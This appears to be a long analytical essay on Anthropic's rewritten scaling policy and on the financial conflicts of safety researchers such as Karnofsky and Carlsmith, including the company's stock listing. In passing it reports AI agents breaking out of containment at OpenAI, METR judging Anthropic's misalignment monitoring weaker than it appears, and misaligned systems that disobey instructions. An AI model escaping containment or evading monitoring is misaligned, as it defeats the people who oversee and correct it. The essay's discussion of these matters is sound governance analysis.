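Competition fits nearly every row better than optimism does. Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, giving the same explanation, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Defending a model against foreign spies also has little to do with whether it is aligned, so optimism about alignment cannot explain why Anthropic gave up that requirement. Karnofsky was not confident about superintelligent systems, and saw a real chance that people would have only an educated guess about how dangerous such systems were.

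But the reasons people give for a decision are weak evidence of their motives. A company would much rather blame its competitors than admit to complacency or greed, and Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic's success. The conditional promises are somewhat better evidence because keeping them could require the company to make sacrifices. But they apply only to models more capable than any Anthropic had at the time, so they required no sacrifice when it made them.

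Competition also can't explain the timing by itself, since Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. By 2026 the promise had become much harder to keep. The company could barely rule out that its best model had crossed one threshold, and it expected it might soon reach others whose requirements it had no way to meet. This fits Yudkowsky's rule about bills coming due. But Karnofsky first proposed the change in February 2025, when he and his colleagues could already see the problem coming, so the proposal was not a last-minute response to the threshold that Anthropic was struggling to rule out a year later.

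Optimism entered the argument earlier, in the premise that a careful lab at the frontier can reduce the danger. Without that premise, falling behind is not a serious loss. Karnofsky's post shows how much depends on this. He wrote that he does not picture success as a logistic curve on which people must either do dramatically better than anyone is on track to do or face almost certain disaster. In his 2023 essay he had used such a curve to argue that his hopes gave people a reason to work harder. The two statements are compatible, because in the post he was rejecting the idea that humanity is stuck on the flat part at the bottom of the curve. But anyone who thinks it is stuck there will see little value in the modest improvements that version 3.0 is meant to encourage, and little loss in Anthropic giving up its place in the race.

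Habryka's position shows what a change in that belief would do. He agreed with Karnofsky that the old RSP could not work, but he wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause. So pessimism would probably not have kept the old RSP in place, but it might have led the company to replace it with something much stricter, or led its staff to leave.

The case gives some support to the racing charge, because hope about alignment helped make staying in the race seem worthwhile when the old rules threatened to force Anthropic out. It gives less support to the complacency charge, because Karnofsky did not argue that safety needed less work and hoped the new goals would get more of it done. But he also wanted the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain" and thought Anthropic should give its business needs some weight, and a complacent executive could say the same. Mowshowitz feared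 that without the threat of having to stop, the company would invest too little in safety, a prediction that can be checked against its later conduct.

### What happened after the rewrite

On 20 October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it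 looked from outside.

The review supports both sides. Anthropic let critical outsiders see unflattering evidence and publish their opinion of it, which Karnofsky had hoped the new policy would encourage. But if the models are safe because their abilities are limited, that protection will disappear as they improve. The old policy was designed for that situation. It would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards worked or stop, unless the company invoked the exception for competitors. Under the new policy, Anthropic can continue even if METR says publicly that the evidence is inadequate.

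Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier lab would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. OpenAI has since paused twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, and after the containment failure of 20 September it paused until 1 October. These pauses show that a lab can stop briefly without losing its place in the race. They do not refute Karnofsky's claim, because together they lasted less than a month and the second was a response to an incident, not a policy threshold.

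Anthropic's delay in November came closer to what it had promised in its first RSP in 2023, whose central idea was that a lab should hold back a model until its safeguards catch up. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei explained that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" for its next generation of models. It therefore put off the main stage of training from November to January, mostly to improve security and alignment. But Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay itself, and no published rule required it to set a standard or to delay at all.

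The delay does not show whether competition or optimism drove the rewrite. If competition was the cause, restraint should return when competitors become more willing to slow down, and if optimism was the cause, it should return when a lab becomes more worried. By November, both changes had happened. OpenAI and others had spoken in favour of a slower pace, and Anthropic had raised its own assessment of the risk.

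### Was the November delay long and costly?

In April, Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would use its competitors as an excuse to take almost any risk if holding back was expensive. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly".

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", given how close the leading companies are to each other. If Anthropic's nearest competitor is three months behind, the delay uses up nearly half its lead. The company made other sacrifices too. It moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety, as one LessWrong reader noted in reply to StanislavKrym. It also decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

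The effect on the danger looks much smaller. In Lifland's response to Amodei, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. At that rate, a lab has to delay training by two to three weeks to postpone those capabilities by one day. The low figure is not surprising, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors did not stop. However, the estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic gives up, which was the subject of Mowshowitz's test.

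The delay does not meet that test. Six weeks is not an extended period for a policy that might once have required a pause of years, and the rise in Anthropic's share price makes it hard to call the cost important. But the delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of the rewrite, that Anthropic would never again hold back a model unless something had already gone wrong.

Anthropic's other pause may be a better test. The company has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, with no end date. Anthropic loses little by waiting while its existing models remain competitive. If a competitor releases a clearly better model, and Anthropic loses customers by holding its own back for months because its filters are not ready, Mowshowitz will have to admit that he was wrong.

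## Whether it matters that some optimists joined the labs

Karnofsky works at Anthropic, a frontier lab that his wife co-founded, which gives critics an easy way to dismiss his optimism. The dates only partly support them, because his family had a stake in Anthropic before he wrote his essay on success without dignity, but he started working there afterward.

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Mathews and Goldman's *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (2025). He and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and he and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario, her brother, while they were engaged. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic. When the essay came out in March 2023, his wife had been helping to run Anthropic, a frontier lab, for about two years. He has also disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI through her.

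In the month he published the essay, Karnofsky began a leave of absence to try working on AI safety directly. He helped run his foundation until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. In spring 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He said he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about that, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

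Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy from the start of 2019 until 31 October 2025, then joined Anthropic in mid-November. He works on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should think and behave.

Two people who joined the same company are a poor sample of the moderates. In his 2023 essay, Karnofsky gave the most credit to conversations with Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, whose careers went differently.

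| | Main jobs | Tie to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, Carnegie, Anthropic | His wife co-founded Anthropic |
| Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, Anthropic | Anthropic pays him partly in shares |
| Christiano | OpenAI, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, the US government's AI Safety Institute | He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was later a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
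| Shulman | Research outside the labs, then the investment fund Situational Awareness | The fund bets on AI |

Carlsmith's old colleagues also moved on. Tom Davidson went to Forethought, a research nonprofit, in early 2025, and Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood Research that summer. People can clearly hold broadly this outlook without working at a lab. But all four people in the table have had some tie to the industry, so none of them is a completely disinterested witness.

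### Did the belief come before the interest?

Some optimists may have joined the labs because of their optimism, since anyone who thinks ordinary effort can make AI safer has a reason to go where people are building it. Having a stake in a lab may instead have made them optimistic, because it is unpleasant to think that your employer, or your wife's company, may kill everyone. Or the same friends, the same movement and a taste for practical work may have made them both hopeful about alignment and drawn to work at Anthropic.

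Karnofsky's stake also influenced his choice of job more directly. He told 80,000 Hours that much of a nonprofit's value is its neutrality, and that nobody would believe he was neutral. He reasoned that he would face many of the drawbacks of working at Anthropic wherever he went, so he might as well work there.

What someone published before taking a job can show whether the job shaped their views. Karnofsky's essay came out 22 months before he joined Anthropic, so his salary there cannot explain it, but his family's stake in the company could. Ruling that out would require knowing how hopeful he was before Anthropic existed, and people still argue about what Open Philanthropy's staff believed then. Carlsmith's case is clearer because, although he already owned some AI-related stocks, he had written about the danger for years before Anthropic offered him any shares.

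Later changes of view are harder to interpret. Karnofsky went from "more than 10%" in 2023 to roughly even odds in 2025, and joined Anthropic in between. If his interest in the company had influenced his estimate, it would have moved it in this direction. But he gave technical reasons for the change, and over the same period he became much gloomier about how society was handling AI. People at a lab also see evidence that outsiders don't, which may be why they change their minds.

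One way to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of having a stake would be to compare people who have seen the same evidence but have different stakes in the conclusion. METR's October review came close to such a comparison. The outside evaluators agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had much less confidence in Anthropic's methods. Financial interest could explain the difference, but so could ordinary pride in one's own work.

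Samuel Marks said that more senior employees at Anthropic tended to be more worried. They presumably own more shares, so this pattern also doesn't fit the simple explanation that financial interest makes people optimistic. But senior employees also know more, and they might be even more worried if they owned no shares.

### Positions that cost money

A person who argues for something that would make them poorer is more likely to believe what they are saying. When Karnofsky moved to Carnegie, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that he was among the perhaps ten people who would lose the most from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that he had publicly said the world would pause if it were up to him. He thought almost everything he advocated would reduce the value of his family's shares if it had any effect.

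This is decent evidence of sincerity, but the expected cost to him was small. Suppose his family's stake is worth $20 billion, a pause would halve its value, and calling for one in an interview raises its probability by one in a million. The interview then costs the family $10,000 in expectation, which is less than many people would pay for a good reputation.

A better test is a decision he can influence that would cost him money. The main example so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, where he pushed for a change that made an expensive pause less likely. He had reasons that didn't depend on money, and some critics with no stake in the company agreed that the old policy was unworkable. Still, when his view mattered most to the company's finances, it matched his own financial interest.

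He is also more reticent about his employer's politics than about AI in general. When 80,000 Hours asked whether Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation, he said he mostly wanted to abstain and leave such decisions to the policy team. He did defend the decision not to back a licensing regime for AI, because he thought Anthropic would have lost a great deal of credibility without getting the regime. He may well be right, but outsiders have little way to check a judgement about what would have happened in Washington.

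The evidence can't distinguish the effect of Karnofsky's financial interest from that of an outlook he shared with the Amodeis. He had lived with them, worked on the same problems and moved in the same circles, so he might have agreed with them even if nobody in his family had owned shares.

### Testimony and argument

An expert's stake in a lab matters a great deal to a listener who relies on the expert's verdict. Suppose an expert with no stake will call alignment manageable 90% of the time if it is, and 30% of the time if it isn't. An expert with a stake will also say so 90% of the time if it is, but 70% of the time if it isn't. The listener starts with even odds that alignment is manageable, then hears one of these experts say that it is.

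With the disinterested expert, the chance that it is manageable rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. With the interested expert, it rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. The interested expert may be honest, but the listener learns less because this expert would probably have called it manageable even if it were not.

A warning from the expert with a stake in the answer is stronger evidence than a reassurance. This expert has a 10% chance of warning that alignment is unmanageable if it is in fact manageable, and a 30% chance if it isn't. A warning therefore lowers the listener's estimate that alignment is manageable from 50% to 25%. That is one reason to take Hubinger's and Carlsmith's warnings seriously. However, the calculation assumes that warnings don't also serve the company. Many people think talk of extinction is a way of advertising how powerful the product is, and anyone who believes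 that should give an insider's warning less weight.

None of this changes whether an expert's reasons are good. Anyone can compare Karnofsky's hopes for AI trained on short tasks with how such systems behave. The agents that broke out of OpenAI would count against those hopes even if neither he nor his spouse had ever owned shares in a lab.

But an expert with a stake in the outcome can choose which reasons to offer. Only people inside a lab may know about an experiment that went badly. Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that outsiders often lack the information to judge a company's decisions, so they stay on guard. Karnofsky agreed this was a real difficulty and didn't claim to have a solution.

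He said that when people hear someone at a company talk, they should think about the speaker's incentives, and "you shouldn't trust them". He said he had never cared much about money but didn't expect anyone to believe him. He wanted people to consider whether his arguments made sense, what he might know that they didn't, and how his views might be distorted.

He added that everyone's views are distorted, by ideology or personal history if not by money. This is true of pessimists too. Someone who has warned of doom for twenty years would find it painful to discover that ordinary effort was enough. If such a person calls alignment unmanageable 90% of the time when it is and 70% of the time when it isn't, then hearing them say so should lower a listener's estimate that alignment is manageable only from 50% to 44%.

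Money still deserves special attention, because listeners know which way it would bias a speaker. An owner of Anthropic shares would obviously prefer the company to keep growing, whereas it is hard to guess whether a philosopher's temperament makes him too hopeful or too gloomy. Karnofsky accepted that people could reasonably treat the financial interest as "an extra big thing", especially in his case.

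### Carlsmith's letter

In his letter about moving to Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology the company and its competitors are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let any of these companies develop superintelligence with today's knowledge.

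Carlsmith also thought that no lab had an adequate plan. He had spent much of a year on the problem, and the most promising plan he knew of was to get lucky or to get AI systems to solve it. Karnofsky hopes for much the same things, but Carlsmith was more frightened by them. Getting lucky would mean that people could control superintelligence without rapid scientific advances, and he didn't think anyone could count on that. Otherwise, people would have to rely on AI systems whose work they could hardly check and which might be working against them, in a field where they could not learn from a fatal mistake. Working through the plan in detail had made him more pessimistic.

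He joined anyway because he thought it might be where he could help most. He considered Anthropic net positive in expectation, since a frontier lab can do useful things that others can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do them. He felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic. But he was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and he warned in a footnote that such a comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any argument that relied on the company to do good when that would severely damage its business.

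His decision also did not depend on Anthropic being good for the world. He thought some people he knew were right to work on safety at institutions much more likely to be harmful. So his move is weaker evidence that he approved of Anthropic than it looks. It shows that he thought his own work would help, which could be true even at a company that does more harm than good.

Carlsmith raised an objection to the work he was going to do. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He gave this some weight but still thought the work was worth trying, partly because a model could also do terrible things while following badly written instructions.

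His case fits poorly with the charge that optimism excuses racing. He wrote that the benefits of advanced AI don't justify the risk of building superintelligence now, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. He wanted governments and companies to make sure nobody builds it until people understand far better how to do so safely. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would.

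### What he may write

Carlsmith negotiated the terms of his public writing before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the company's communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. He said that if he couldn't write as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

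Carlsmith has since written *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on a subject that is awkward for any AI company. He noted at the top that he works at Anthropic and was not speaking for it. This suggests that the formal terms of his employment give him real freedom. Social pressure is harder to observe because it can keep essays from being written. Carlsmith acknowledged that pressure and added that people receive an employee's views on AI differently, which can discourage the employee from sharing them.

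A reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it would be safe. Carlsmith said he supported the right kind of ban but wanted to work out what sort of public support it should require, and that he might still sign. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, so working at a lab did not prevent it. His reason is normal for a philosopher, but reasons of this kind also let people put off an awkward decision indefinitely.

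He also worried that the job might change his beliefs. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic, but he sensibly refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views, because he might learn something that justified it. Readers can compare what he writes later with his earlier work, which they can't do for someone who first wrote about AI as a lab employee.

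### Should safety staff own shares?

The sharpest argument about the letter was over equity. One LessWrong reader thought people who help judge whether a company's AI is safe should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose huge sums if they decide it isn't. For example, someone with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million by recommending a delay that cut the share price by a fifth, but would lose nothing if the company had paid them the same amount in cash.

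An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that he could not remember thinking about them when he argued for something commercially costly. He felt much more biased by his friends, his status and his wish not to hurt anyone's feelings. He had considered irrevocably committing all his shares to charity, but mainly so that outsiders could see at least one employee without this bias. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Someone else said that if colleagues distort judgement even more than money does, Carlsmith should decline the shares and also plan how to handle his colleagues' influence.

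There was also a case for keeping the shares. Within the company, a person who says "this will cost me as much as it costs you" may be more persuasive than a colleague with no shares to lose. But most people outside the company can't tell what is in its interest, so having no financial stake is probably more useful when speaking to them.

Carlsmith agreed that equity in his employer created a real conflict of interest, and said he didn't want it to lead him to increase the danger from AI. But he wasn't willing to turn down so much money lightly. He could donate it, and he also wanted freedom, security, help for his family and perhaps the means to raise children. He openly weighed selfish reasons as well as altruistic ones. He decided to accept the equity for now, if he stayed long enough to receive it, and to reconsider as his role or the state of AI changed.

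Reconsidering later is a weak safeguard because the shares may affect that decision too. They will matter most when he has the most influence and the company is worth the most. A fixed rule, such as selling everything on the first permitted date, would have been a stronger safeguard.

Carlsmith was unsure what the general rule should be. Companies could pay all their staff in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash while matching their colleagues' total pay. If safety staff gave up their shares without compensation, they would take a large pay cut, and researchers who care somewhat about both safety and money might choose to make models more capable instead. Equal pay in cash avoids this problem but leaves some incentive to please the company because, as Carlsmith pointed out, people also worry about losing their salaries.

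### Too many careful people in one place

Even if nobody's judgement changes, it may be harmful for so many careful people to work at one lab. Carlsmith warned that they might start to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company, that other organisations might need them more, and that if Anthropic goes wrong, so will a large part of the field. He thought the concern was real and that he was making the problem slightly worse, but he considered his particular job a good enough reason to join anyway.

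The concentration also affects how much outsiders can learn from expert agreement. Suppose ten of the interested experts from the earlier example all call alignment manageable. If they reached their views independently, a listener who began at even odds should be about 92% confident. If nine of them adopted the tenth's view, the listener should be only 56% confident. If the ten share an office and an employer, the listener's confidence should be somewhere in between.

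Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that of every ten talented people who care about safety, perhaps eight or nine should go to the most responsible company they can find, and the rest to a worse one. He thought that people do better work among like-minded colleagues, and that if most of them joined reckless companies, being reckless would give those companies a recruiting advantage. He had also noticed that when safety staff leave a company, it tends to move other employees into their jobs, so a safety-minded person who joins a reckless lab may only free someone else to work on capabilities.

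The advice would send most of the talent to companies like his own, and he has warned about that kind of convenience in others. His point about recruiting is still good, but he was comparing AI companies with one another, and he also said people could do excellent safety work outside them. Governments and independent evaluators can't check the labs well if nearly everyone who understands the models works for one.

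Wiblin preferred to make sure every lab had at least a few people who could raise concerns before sending the rest wherever they would thrive. He drew on Buck Shlegeris's post "Ten people on the inside", about how much a handful of such people might achieve. Karnofsky thought the approach was legitimate but believed that people who had tried it had mostly been disappointed.

### When a job looks like an endorsement

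When someone known for worrying about AI risk joins Anthropic, the move may lower other people's estimates of the risk, even if everything that person writes should raise them. An official who has heard only that Carlsmith took a job there could reasonably assume that he thinks the company has the danger under control.

Carlsmith wrote the letter partly to prevent this. He said his choice to join Anthropic implied some endorsement, because he would have been less comfortable at some of its competitors. But he believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders. He thought he might have pushed harder for regulation and spoken more openly about loss of control. He would not feel obliged to defend the company or to object publicly every time he disagreed with it.

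Carlsmith's letter is a good remedy for the false impression his job title gives, but many more people will see only the title than will read the letter. One reader suggested that employees who share his views should press Anthropic's policy staff to present those views to governments. If Anthropic told legislators what Carlsmith wrote, the false impression would largely disappear.

### What the stock listing changed

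When Wiblin interviewed Karnofsky in July 2025, Wiblin guessed that the Karnofsky family's stake in Anthropic was worth tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. It is worth far more since Anthropic's listing in November 2026. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. Their combined stake was therefore worth $140 billion. Dario Amodei has said the founders own roughly equal shares, which would give each about $20 billion before the pledge and about $4 billion after it.

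Wiblin's guess was probably too low even in 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion early that year, which would have made the same share of the company worth around $800 million.

The pledges reduce the founders' personal stake but not necessarily their conflict of interest. Suppose a founder plans to give away $16 billion and believes a charity can save a life for every $5,000. If the share price falls by 1%, the gift shrinks by $160 million, enough to save 32,000 lives. A sincere altruist might find that loss very painful, though a selfish billionaire would hardly notice it. People who joined Anthropic to do good could therefore feel more pressure to protect the share price because they intend to give the money away.

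This kind of interest can also spread beyond the company. Pollard reported that nonprofits are hoping for donations from newly rich employees. If safety organisations come to depend on these donations, their researchers will have some interest in Anthropic's success too, and disinterested experts will be harder to find.

On the other hand, the listing makes it much easier to get rid of a conflict of interest. Employees of a private company can sell shares only when it arranges an opportunity, while owners of listed shares can normally sell on any trading day. But many of Anthropic's staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and the company plans to begin the main training of its next model in January. Some of the people who judge whether that model is ready will therefore have much of their wealth in Anthropic shares, even if they would rather sell.

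The listing also weakened one of Karnofsky's reasons for his family keeping its stake. In 2024 he wrote that his wife's shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how the company was run. He added that the decision was hers, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company his wife led even if she owned none of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders jointly control 50.1% of the general vote through a single share with no economic value, so they no longer need large holdings of ordinary shares to keep that control.

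Anthropic intends the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect most of the board, to be "financially disinterested". The critics of Carlsmith's equity wanted a similar safeguard for people who judge the models. But as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, and they are the people whose wealth depends most on the share price.
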